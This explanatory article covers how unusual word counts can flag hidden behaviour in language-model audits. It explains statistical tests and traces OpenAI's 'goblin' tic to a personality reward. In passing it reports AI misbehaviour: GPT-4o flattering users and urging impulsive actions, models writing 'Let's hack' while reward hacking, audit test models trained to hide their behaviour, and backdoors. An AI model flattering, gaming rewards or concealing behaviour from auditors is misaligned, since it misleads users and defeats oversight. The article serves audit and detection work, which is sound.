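# Unusual word counts as signs of hidden behaviour in language models

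## What word counts are for in a model audit

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). This makes it a lexical outlier, meaning a word, phrase or symbol whose rate in a model's text is far from its rate in a chosen comparison text. A simple program can find outliers by counting the words in millions of replies, at almost no cost. But explaining an outlier takes people, computing time and often access to the model's training records, and many turn out to have mundane causes, so auditors have to decide which ones justify the effort.

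Word counting is usually part of an audit, a structured search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text piece by piece). Audits take a lot of work, largely because a model may behave oddly only when someone asks the right question, and nobody knows beforehand which question that is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which tests a different shortcut, describes this search over prompts as the laborious part of a normal behavioural audit. Word counting can instead start from text the model has already written for its users or in earlier tests.

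Auditors also need to check whether a method works, which is hard to do on an ordinary model because nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviours it has, if any. Researchers therefore train test models to have a hidden behaviour that they choose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this with 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026).

### Tokens, transcripts and baselines

A language model reads and writes in tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes these as whole words, parts of words or single characters, and puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary is based on how often strings of characters occur in a large body of text, so common words tend to have their own token, while rare words are split into several.

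Tokenizers can also split a single symbol into several tokens. *ChatGPT tokens and Unicode* (2025) shows that the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older ChatGPT model, splits a snowman into two tokens and a rocket emoji into three. A table of token counts for that model therefore has no row for the rocket, only rows for its fragments, which can also appear in other symbols.

Tokenizers differ between models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, unlike the number of bytes. Token counts can differ even between two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same input can produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as it did for Opus 4.6. At the top of that range, a word's frequency in the same text would drop from 2 to about 1.5 per 1,000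 tokens.

Auditors count words in transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one run of an AI agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's transcript contains commands and their results as well as prose, so a careful auditor counts the model's own words separately from everything else.

Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer and often includes things the answer leaves out. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it an incomplete representation of how the model reaches its output, so not finding a worrying word there is weak reassurance.

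A word count is unusual only relative to a baseline, the text that an investigator compares it with. Compared with newspaper articles, a coding assistant would over-use "function" and "file" simply because it writes about code. An earlier model's replies to the same prompts are a far better baseline, because the subject matter stays roughly the same and most of the remaining differences come from the models. A ratio also doesn't show how common the word was to begin with. A rare word can still be rare after a 175% rise, which nearly triples its use.

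### Where a model picks up its words

Two stages of training matter for the cases in later sections, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. The company starts from a base model that has already learned from a very large amount of text. It then applies supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model on example responses written by people or existing models. The model learns to produce text like the examples, including their wording, so if an older model wrote some of them, the new model can pick up its verbal habits.

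In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely and those like the lower-scoring ones less likely. The model learns only from these scores, without a target text to copy. If responses containing a certain word score slightly higher, perhaps because the word tends to come with a playful tone that earns more reward, the word can spread over many updates even though no one asked for it. OpenAI mixes many signals with different weights (correctness, helpfulness, safety, what users like) and concedes that each signal "has its quirks".

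When a word seems over-used, the example texts and the reward scores are two obvious places for an investigator to look. Outsiders usually can't inspect either, which limits what they can establish about a commercial model from its output alone.

### Named words and whole vocabularies

Investigators count words in two different ways. In a named-word search, they choose a few words before counting. The goblin count began this way, when a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add both words to a check of verbal tics. With two words on the list, there are only two chances of a false alarm, so a difference that would occur by chance one time in a hundred is worth some attention.

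If an investigator chooses a word after noticing it in the same transcripts that the program counts, the high count partly repeats that observation, so a fair test needs fresh text. A search for named words also misses any word that nobody thought to include. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find an agent's refusals, and missed refusals that used other words.

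A vocabulary scan compares every token with its baseline rate, instead of checking only a chosen list of words. It can find a word that no one would have guessed, which is useful when the behaviour is hidden. But testing so many tokens produces false positives. The GPT-3.5 Turbo tokenizer has 100,256 possible tokens. If two models write in exactly the same way, a program that flags any difference large enough to occur by chance only one time in a hundred should flag about 1,000 tokens. With a threshold of one in a thousand, it should still flag about 100. Real totals would be lower, since most of the vocabulary hardly occurs in any one sample, but the list would still be long enough to include a few words that look sinister to someone hoping to find hidden behaviour.

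To keep the chance of even one false alarm across the whole vocabulary below one in twenty, the simplest correction requires each token to show a difference that luck would produce only about once in two million tries. The same count for the same word can therefore be decent evidence in a search for a word named in advance, but close to worthless in a scan of every token. An auditor can address this by scanning one batch of transcripts, writing down the words that stand out, and then counting only those words in a second batch.

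### What an outlier can indicate

An unusual count that passes these checks, and that the prompts don't explain, may still be only a habit of style, such as a pet metaphor, a favourite punctuation mark or a stock way of opening a reply. A rough test is to replace the word with a plain synonym and see whether anything else in the reply needs to change. If the advice, the code and the decision to help or refuse all stay the same, the habit mainly affects how the reply reads.

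Other outliers may come from a fault in training that also affects behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems to have had such a fault. Among other changes, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers had worried about the model's tone and style, and some thought that it "felt" slightly off. Formal evaluations and trials with users looked good, so OpenAI launched the update anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI does not mention word counts in its published account, so the episode is not evidence that counting works. But it shows that changes in tone and conduct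 can share a cause, which is a reason to investigate an outlier before dismissing it as "only style".

The most serious possibility is that an unusual word count reflects a disposition that matters for safety. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, whether or not anyone intended it, such as a tendency to cheat on tasks or deceive users. Sometimes the words describe the behaviour almost directly. Korbak and colleagues note that models which exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data often write phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chain of thought. Context still matters, because a model working through an authorised security exercise would also have good reason to write "hack".

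The size of an unusual word count is weak evidence of whether the behaviour behind it is dangerous. A quirk in the training reward can make a harmless word many times more common, and a dangerous tendency that appears in one run out of ten thousand may barely change any word's rate.

### What "hidden" means here

In a model audit, a hidden behaviour can be one that the model is concealing, or one that the developers did not intend and so had no reason to look for. For example, OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding mentions of goblins.

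A behaviour can also be hidden in the sense that the model does not disclose it when asked. The builders of test models often train them not to disclose it, because a model that confesses is easy to audit. In the work by Sheshadri and colleagues, models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before such training, and on about 2% after the more effective version of it. An ordinary model may fail to disclose a habit simply because nothing in its training gave it an accurate description of its own output. Asking takes little effort and is worth doing, but a denial is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

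Finally, a behaviour may not be visible in any single transcript. One "little goblin" in one answer looks like a joke. Similarly, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an assistant that ended almost every message with the same offer to continue across eight turns of one conversation, though any one of the offers would have been unremarkable. Counting works best for such patterns, because someone who reads transcripts one at a time, however carefully, cannot notice that a word has become three times as common since the previous model. It is least useful for a behaviour that appears only in a rare situation and involves ordinary words.

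### Flags and findings

An unusual word count, however extreme, is a flag, which means it gives someone a reason to investigate. A finding is a claim about the model's behaviour that investigation has confirmed, for instance because someone read the transcripts, reproduced the behaviour with new prompts or traced it to a cause in training. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creature words, it found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were tics of the same kind, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

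Medicine has long divided the work this way. *NHS screening explained* compares a screening test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition and are offered further investigation. Some of those who remain don't have the condition (false positives), and some who pass through do (false negatives). A test's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags.

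A word count can be useful in an audit even if its precision is low. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain some bad behaviour. A word count flags 60 of those 100, along with 1% of the other transcripts, which is 999. Recall is 60%, and precision is about 6% (60 out of 1,059). Someone who reads the 1,059 flagged transcripts will find 60 real cases, whereas 1,059 transcripts picked at random would contain about one.

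Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) makes the same point about tumours. If only 10 of the 100,000 transcripts were bad, the same count would flag about 6 of them along with some 1,000 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 0.6%. Whether the count would still be worth using depends on how much work the second check takes and how bad the behaviour is.

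Sheahan used a similarly weak flag, a worsening in the user's mood, on real ChatGPT conversations. Flagged conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Even so, if one in fifty ordinary conversations contained a violation, about twenty-four of every twenty-five flagged conversations would be false alarms. The flag was useful because a more expensive check followed, in which reasoning models read the conversations and worked out what, if anything, the assistant had done wrong.

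The arrangement fails when nobody does that check, because people then start sharing the list of odd words as if it were a list of faults. It also fails when people take an empty list as proof that the model has no faults. The NHS guide warns that a low-chance result does not guarantee protection, and in the invented example above the count missed 40 of the 100 bad transcripts.

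## Deciding whether a word is over-used

Two batches of replies from the same model will rarely contain a word the same number of times, so before reading transcripts, investigators need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Most of the useful methods come from linguists and political scientists, who worked on this problem long before chatbots existed.

This section uses one example throughout, with invented counts. An old model uses a word in 20 of 100,000 replies, and its successor uses it in 55 of 100,000. This is a 175% rise, the same as OpenAI measured for "goblin".

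### The rate ratio and its standard error

The rate ratio is the new rate divided by the old one, here 2.75. Statisticians usually take its natural logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from zero. The log of 2.75 is 1.01.

The standard error measures how much this figure would typically move if someone drew fresh replies from the same two models. For a rare word, a good approximation is

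standard error = √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

where y₁ is the number of new replies that contain the word and y₂ is the number of old ones. With 55 and 20, it comes to 0.26. Most of that comes from the smaller count. Even with a perfect measurement of the new model's rate, the 20 old replies would leave an error of 0.22.

Dividing the log ratio by its standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and no change. Here z is about 3.9. If there were no real change, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 9,000 tries. We can be much less sure of the size of the rise than that there was one. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.65 to 4.6, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 65% to 360%.

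By convention, a z beyond 1.96 counts as significant in a single test, so 3.9 is more than enough if the investigator named the word in advance. In a scan of 50,000 words, however, about five could pass 3.9 by chance, and correcting for that many tests raises the threshold to about 4.9. If the word's rates stayed the same, the investigator would need roughly 160,000 replies from each model to reach that threshold. With a million replies from each, of which 550 and 200 contained the word, the standard error would fall to 0.08 and z would rise to about 12.

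### Very rare words

The z calculation assumes that counts follow a bell curve, which works badly when counts are tiny, as they are for most words in a text. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, notes that words rarer than one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of ordinary English newswire. Suppose a word is expected to appear 0.01 times in a sample. The chance of seeing it at least once is about one in a hundred, but the bell curve makes that chance more than 10²⁰ times too small. A single chance appearance therefore looks like overwhelming evidence that the word is over-used.

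Dunning's remedy is to compare two explanations of the counts directly. In one, both texts share a single underlying rate p. In the other, each text has its own rate, p₁ or p₂. The statistic, which linguists now call G², is

G² = 2 [log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂)]

where L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Here k is the number of hits in a text, n is the number of chances for a hit, and each rate takes the value that fits the data best. A large G² means that a single shared rate fits much worse than two separate ones. For the invented word it comes to 17.0. The thresholds are the squares of the earlier ones, 3.84 for a word named in advance and about 24 for the scan, so the verdicts are the same. Counts of 20 and 55 are large enough that the choice between z and G² hardly matters.

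The choice of test matters a lot for rarer items. Dunning looked for words that go together in 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. The chi-squared test, an older method that relies on the bell curve, ranked pairs that occurred exactly once at the top, such as "wood pulp" and "window frames". The top of the G² list included "the Swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Of the 2,693 pairs he analysed, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test to be valid, and all 11 contained "the".

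### Log-odds with a prior

An auditor who scans a whole vocabulary also has to rank the results, because nobody can investigate thousands of words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared several rankings on US Senate speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's put "the" and "to" near the top, because the rates of very common words vary most. Dividing one rate by the other had the opposite problem of favouring rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

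Many people deal with this by ignoring words below some minimum count. For example, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares model and human continuations of the same prompts, and gives a score of zero to any word with a model count below 20. This removes the silliest results, but Monroe and colleagues argue that a cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the top of the list then tends to fill with words that barely pass it.

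Their own solution starts with a Dirichlet prior, a starting guess about the rates of all the words at once. In practice it works like adding a batch of imaginary text to each side before counting. The score for one word is

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

with these symbols:

- y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the new and the old text.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in the two texts.
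- α is the number of imaginary occurrences of this word that the prior adds to each side.
- α₀ is the total number of imaginary words added to each side, which is the sum of α over the vocabulary.

Each fraction is the word's odds, its occurrences divided by the occurrences of everything else. If the two odds are equal, δ is zero. The variance of δ is approximately 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α), and dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives a z-score for the ranking.

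The same arithmetic works for counts of replies instead of words. In the invented example, the prior adds 10,000 imaginary replies to each side, and the word's average rate across both models sets α. For the word with 55 and 20 hits, α is about 4, δ is 0.90 and z is 3.7, slightly lower than before. A much rarer word that appears in three new replies and no old ones has an infinite raw ratio, so it would top any list of ratios. With an α of 0.15, the prior makes its δ finite, at 3.0, but that is still well above 0.90. Dividing by its standard error of 2.6 then gives a z of only about 1.2, which ranks it below the first word.

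Some researchers give every word the same small α. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does this, but also scores each word separately on two benchmarks and ranks it by the lower of the two z-scores, so that a word prominent in only one kind of task ranks lower.

The alternative is an informative prior, which sets each α in proportion to the word's frequency in a larger body of text. *X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses explanations of automated vehicles' actions, uses its full corpus. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics, with a prior equivalent to 500 words per party per day. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words on abortion, and the words that replaced them included "infant", "brutal" and "brain". The prior shrinks scores most for words that are about as common in the abortion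 speeches as elsewhere. If an auditor builds the prior only from the two batches being compared, it will shrink almost every word's score to the same degree and do little to improve the ranking.

### Words that come in clusters

All of this assumes that each appearance of a word is independent of the others. In real text, a word that has appeared once is much more likely to appear again. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured this in Associated Press stories, about 0.6% of which mentioned the Panamanian general Manuel Noriega. If mentions were independent, about one story in 28,000 would have mentioned him twice, but about one in 220 did.

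Names and topical words cluster much more than grammatical ones. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 stories, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of a story, it appeared again in the second half 27% of the time, compared with 5% for "except". The word for a creature in a bedtime story would presumably cluster like "Kennedy", so once a chatbot has introduced a goblin, its next few replies are likely to mention it too.

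Repeated use of a word within a conversation can undo an apparently solid result. Suppose the invented word appears in four replies in each conversation that contains it. The 20 old replies then come from only 5 conversations, and the 55 new ones from about 14. The variance is four times as large, so the standard error doubles to 0.52 and z falls from 3.9 to about 1.9, which narrowly misses the usual threshold even for a word named in advance.

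| Invented data | Log ratio | Standard error | z | Word named in advance (needs 1.96) | Scan of 50,000 words (needs 4.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 against 20, in 100,000 replies each | 1.01 | 0.26 | 3.9 | Passes | Fails |
| 550 against 200, in 1,000,000 replies each | 1.01 | 0.08 | 12 | Passes | Passes |
| 55 against 20, with four times the variance | 1.01 | 0.52 | 1.9 | Narrowly fails | Fails |

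*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case from British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times, and both the chi-squared and G² tests put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in 10,000. But all 408 uses by men came from one book. Tests that compared rates book by book found the gap compatible with chance, with p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

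An auditor should count the transcripts that contain a word as well as its total occurrences. If both rise, the habit has probably spread to more conversations. If only the occurrences rise, a few transcripts may be responsible, or the model may repeat the word more once it has used it. Linguists have also begun to consider both kinds of count. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, separates measures of how often a word occurs from measures of how widely it is spread across texts, and Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, argues that a ranking should use both instead of a single score such as G².

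The bootstrap is a good way to test the difference. The investigator draws whole conversations at random from each side, allowing repeats, recounts the word, and does this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. If one conversation contains most of the uses, the gap will vary widely depending on whether that conversation is drawn. Another option is a statistical model that gives each document its own word rates. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) describes one that uses the Dirichlet distribution to represent the variation between documents. If that variation shrinks to zero, the model becomes the ordinary one that ignores clustering.

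### Why large samples always find something

In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two equal piles. The piles did not differ meaningfully, but the chi-squared test found "significant" differences for many words, including most of the common ones. The average error term, which should have been about 0.5, was 18.8 for the ten most frequent words. Kilgarriff argued that nobody chooses words at random, so the hypothesis of randomness is always false, and a test on a large enough sample will always reject it.

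Lijffijt and colleagues accept the problem but attribute it to the choice of test. Kilgarriff had shuffled whole texts and then used a test that treats every word as an independent draw, so clustering alone could produce his scores. Lijffijt's team ran a similar experiment 500 times, each time splitting 400 samples of fiction into two random groups and testing 3,302 words. With random groups, a sound test should give evenly spread p-values, with one in ten below 0.1 and one in a hundred below 0.01. The chi-squared test failed this check for 58% of words and G², Dunning's remedy for rare words, failed it for 65%, so G² doesn't solve the clustering problem. The bootstrap failed for only 3.6%, mostly words that were infrequent or concentrated in a few texts. It was also the most reliable of the six tests they tried for words with only 20 to 50 occurrences across both groups.

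This seems a convincing answer to Kilgarriff's experiment, but not to his broader point that, even with the right test, a large sample will detect real differences too small to care about. Two versions of a model have different internal settings, so they probably differ at least slightly in how often they use almost every word. If an ordinary word goes from 20% of replies to 20.2%, z is about 11 with ten million replies from each version. The invented word's z was only slightly higher, at 12 in a million replies, although its use rose by 175% and the ordinary word's by 1%.

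A z-score therefore shows only whether chance could explain the gap. To judge the gap's size, an auditor needs the ratio with its confidence interval and the absolute change, which for the invented word is 35 extra replies per 100,000. None of these measures shows whether the word matters. A model that starts writing "colour" instead of "color" would produce a very large z-score because the change is real, even though it is only a change of spelling.

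Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, argues that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests, because a collection of naturally occurring texts doesn't meet the sampling assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language as a whole. Auditors are better placed because they can draw prompts at random from a defined list and have the model answer each one as many times as they like. Their conclusions then apply to that model on that kind of prompt, and may not hold for the prompts users send next month.

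### Choosing the baseline

A statistical test can't correct for a poor comparison. A z-score shows only that two batches of text differ, and they can differ for many reasons besides a change in the model's habits. One reason that is easy to miss is a change in the mix of users. Suppose the invented word appears in 1% of replies to people playing fantasy games and 0.01% of replies to everyone else. If players go from 1% of the traffic to 4.5%, the overall rate goes from about 20 to about 55 per 100,000 replies, which accounts for the whole 175% rise without any change in the model.

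Topic can affect a comparison of word counts even when every model is given the same task. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used log-odds with an informative prior to find the two-word phrases typical of each of several models in 145,090 texts. The list for GLM-4-32B included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which look like features of style. The list for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root" and "zk snark", cryptography terms that partly reflect what the model was writing about.

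Giving both models the same prompts removes differences in users and most differences in topic. The models should also have the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), tools, and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen). If the prompts come from real use, they should come from one period and one mix of users. The program should count whole words rather than tokens, in case the two versions have different tokenizers. Human writing is a weaker baseline for comparing two versions, partly because recent human text may already contain words that chatbots overuse.

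Reply length also affects word counts. If the new model's replies are 30% longer, each has about 30% more chances to contain any given word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts* avoids this by using a 12-token window from each continuation, and it limits the effect of repetition by counting a word at most once per window. An auditor could do the same with, say, the first 200 words of each reply, though this would miss habits that appear mainly in closing lines.

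Giving both models the same prompts also allows a more sensitive test. Suppose both models used the invented word on 10 prompts. That leaves 45 prompts where only the new model used it and 10 where only the old one did. If nothing had changed, those 55 prompts should split roughly evenly. The actual split gives a z of about 4.7 instead of 3.9, which is still slightly below the threshold for a full scan.

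Comparing two runs of the old model on the same prompts also helps to estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect in the real comparison, because any word that stands out between the two runs is due to noise or a bug in the counting program.

### Testing a behaviour score instead of words

An investigator who already knows which behaviour to worry about can test for it directly. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a company that keeps updating its model, or a regulator who wants to check that a model still behaves as it did when it passed an evaluation. The auditor only needs to send prompts and read replies.

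Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models' scores differ. A small neural network, trained only on the earlier rounds, chooses the bets by turning each score into a number φ. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

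where b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's, and ε is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. Since φ always stays between −½ and ½, the gambler can never lose everything in one round. If the models' scores differ by no more than ε, no way of betting makes money on average. The test declares a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, that means a wealth of 20.

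The main guarantee is that if no change exceeds the tolerance, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the result is clear. With an ordinary z-test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first z above 1.96 would produce far more than 5% false alarms. Richter and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually detect any change larger than the tolerance, provided that the network learns well enough from the scores.

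The proof of these guarantees assumes that each round is independent of the wealth so far, which fits fresh prompts drawn at random better than successive turns of one conversation. The test also requires a program that can score the behaviour. Such programs exist for toxicity and translation quality, but Richter and colleagues acknowledge that measuring deception is still an open problem. The test still works if the scores are somewhat noisy.

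The researchers fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also tried a strict tolerance setting, based on how much Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. They treated any larger shift as a real change. The test then flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. The most toxic model in the comparison was one of these five, rather than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

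Testing one behaviour score avoids the multiple-comparison problem, since there is one hypothesis instead of 50,000. It also uses the data more efficiently, because every reply has a toxicity score. An auditor could apply the same betting method to a single word by scoring each reply 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. For the invented word, more than 99.9% of replies don't contain it and so leave the wealth unchanged. Even a gambler who knew the best stake from the start would typically need about 35,000 prompts to reach a wealth of 20. A scan of 50,000 words would require a wealth of one million, which would take about 160,000 prompts.

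However, the test can detect only changes that affect the chosen score. A toxicity score would probably have missed the goblins, since a cheerful reply about goblins isn't toxic. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for very isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Word counts have the same weakness, because neither method can detect a backdoor if none of the prompts contains its trigger.

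## How OpenAI traced "goblin" to a training reward

OpenAI published its account of the word "goblin" on 29 April 2026, about five months after it first counted the word's uses. The count was quick, and most of the work went into finding out which users saw the word, which training signal favoured it, and why it also appeared where that signal didn't apply.

### Complaints first, then a count

After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

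OpenAI says the rise did not look especially alarming, and the company seems not to have investigated further for months. That was defensible because the count did not indicate a cause or any harm, although ChatGPT has so many users that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance.

The habit may also predate GPT-5.1, as OpenAI concedes. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) searched a personal chat history and found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from November 2024, then frequently in March and April 2025. One person's chats can't establish a rate, and people have long called unexplained technical faults gremlins. Still, later training may have amplified a habit the models already had.

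Use of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and users noticed this rise too. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. One of the model's replies included a warning about "legal goblins", and another described exclusions hiding "like little goblins". Both are metaphors in practical advice, so the topics of the conversations don't explain them. Other forum users guessed that the word was a compact way to describe a messy system, or that OpenAI had planted it as a watermark. OpenAI then began a second analysis to look for the cause.

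### Which users saw the goblins

At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the replies shows how concentrated the habit was:

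(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

An average Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average reply from the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI took this breakdown as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But the breakdown could not show that training was the cause. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot might ask more questions about fantasy games. The breakdown also did not explain the third of mentions that came from users who had not chosen Nerdy.

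### Comparing replies to the same task

The word had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying it. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared the scores of the model's responses during reinforcement learning. It compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Since the task was the same, the users' interests could not explain a difference in scores.

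The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

That percentage is the share of datasets in which the creature responses did better. OpenAI doesn't report how much better they did or how many datasets there were. The smallest number of datasets that would give this percentage is 21, with the creature responses ahead in 16. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 40 tries, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to arise by chance.

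The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the tone of the responses containing it. A response that mentions a goblin probably has a livelier tone throughout, and may have scored well for that. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" and scoring the response again could help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The word would spread in either case, but if the reward favours whimsy in general, blocking "goblin" may just lead the model to use another whimsical word.

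### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond those responses, OpenAI tracked the two words during training, both with the prompt and without it. The rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. The prompt itself could not have caused the rise in responses written without it.

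OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model as a whole. This is a reasonable inference, but some other part of the same training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward to see whether the rise disappeared would be a stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

Experiments on much smaller models suggest that such transfer happens only under some conditions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on replies that all mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. One model, Llama 3.1, mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under the training prompt and in 51% under the others.

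With more distinctive training prompts, the habit could stay almost entirely confined to those prompts. Averaged over three prompts, goblins appeared in 64% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. But if the model had first learned the habit in a round of training with no system prompt, the same procedure raised the share of replies with goblins under other prompts from 46% after that first round to 68%.

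Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the character a model adopts when nobody specifies one. They think it influences the model's behaviour under every other persona. On this view, the effects of OpenAI's Nerdy training would have spread most easily if the default persona already had a slight tendency to mention goblins, and the older "gremlin" sightings fit that. The comparison with OpenAI's model is loose, because these small models learned by copying examples in which every reply had a goblin, whereas OpenAI's model learned from scores.

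### The feedback loop

Later training can also spread a habit when a developer reuses a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI proposes that this created a feedback loop, though the evidence is stronger for some steps in the loop than for others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A reward favours playful style | OpenAI designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality | Known from the design |
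| Some high-scoring responses contain creature words | Responses with the words did better in 76.2% of datasets | Measured |
| The words become more common in responses during training | Rates rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| Some of these responses become fine-tuning examples | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" | Presence measured, origin not shown |
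| The model uses the words even more readily | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did | Rise measured, cause inferred |

The weakest part of OpenAI's explanation is the reuse of old responses. OpenAI found creature words in the fine-tuning data but doesn't say how many examples there were, which model wrote them, or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. However, mentions rose with GPT-5.5, which supports the explanation. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, so mentions should have fallen if the prompt had been the main cause.

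### Related words and the frogs

Investigators who know of only two overused words may be seeing only a small part of a habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data further, it found that "troll", "ogre", "raccoon" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI doesn't explain why frogs weren't a tic, but a likely reason is that users ask about them, for example in questions about pond life. Mentions of a real animal can still be a tic, as they were with pigeons. To tell the difference, someone has to read the passages and check whether the user's question called for the creature. Even goblins are relevant in a reply to someone planning a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

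A word list also can't detect a creature that the model draws. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters and got something that looked much more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A single clumsy drawing is very weak evidence, though.

### Removing the cause or hiding the word

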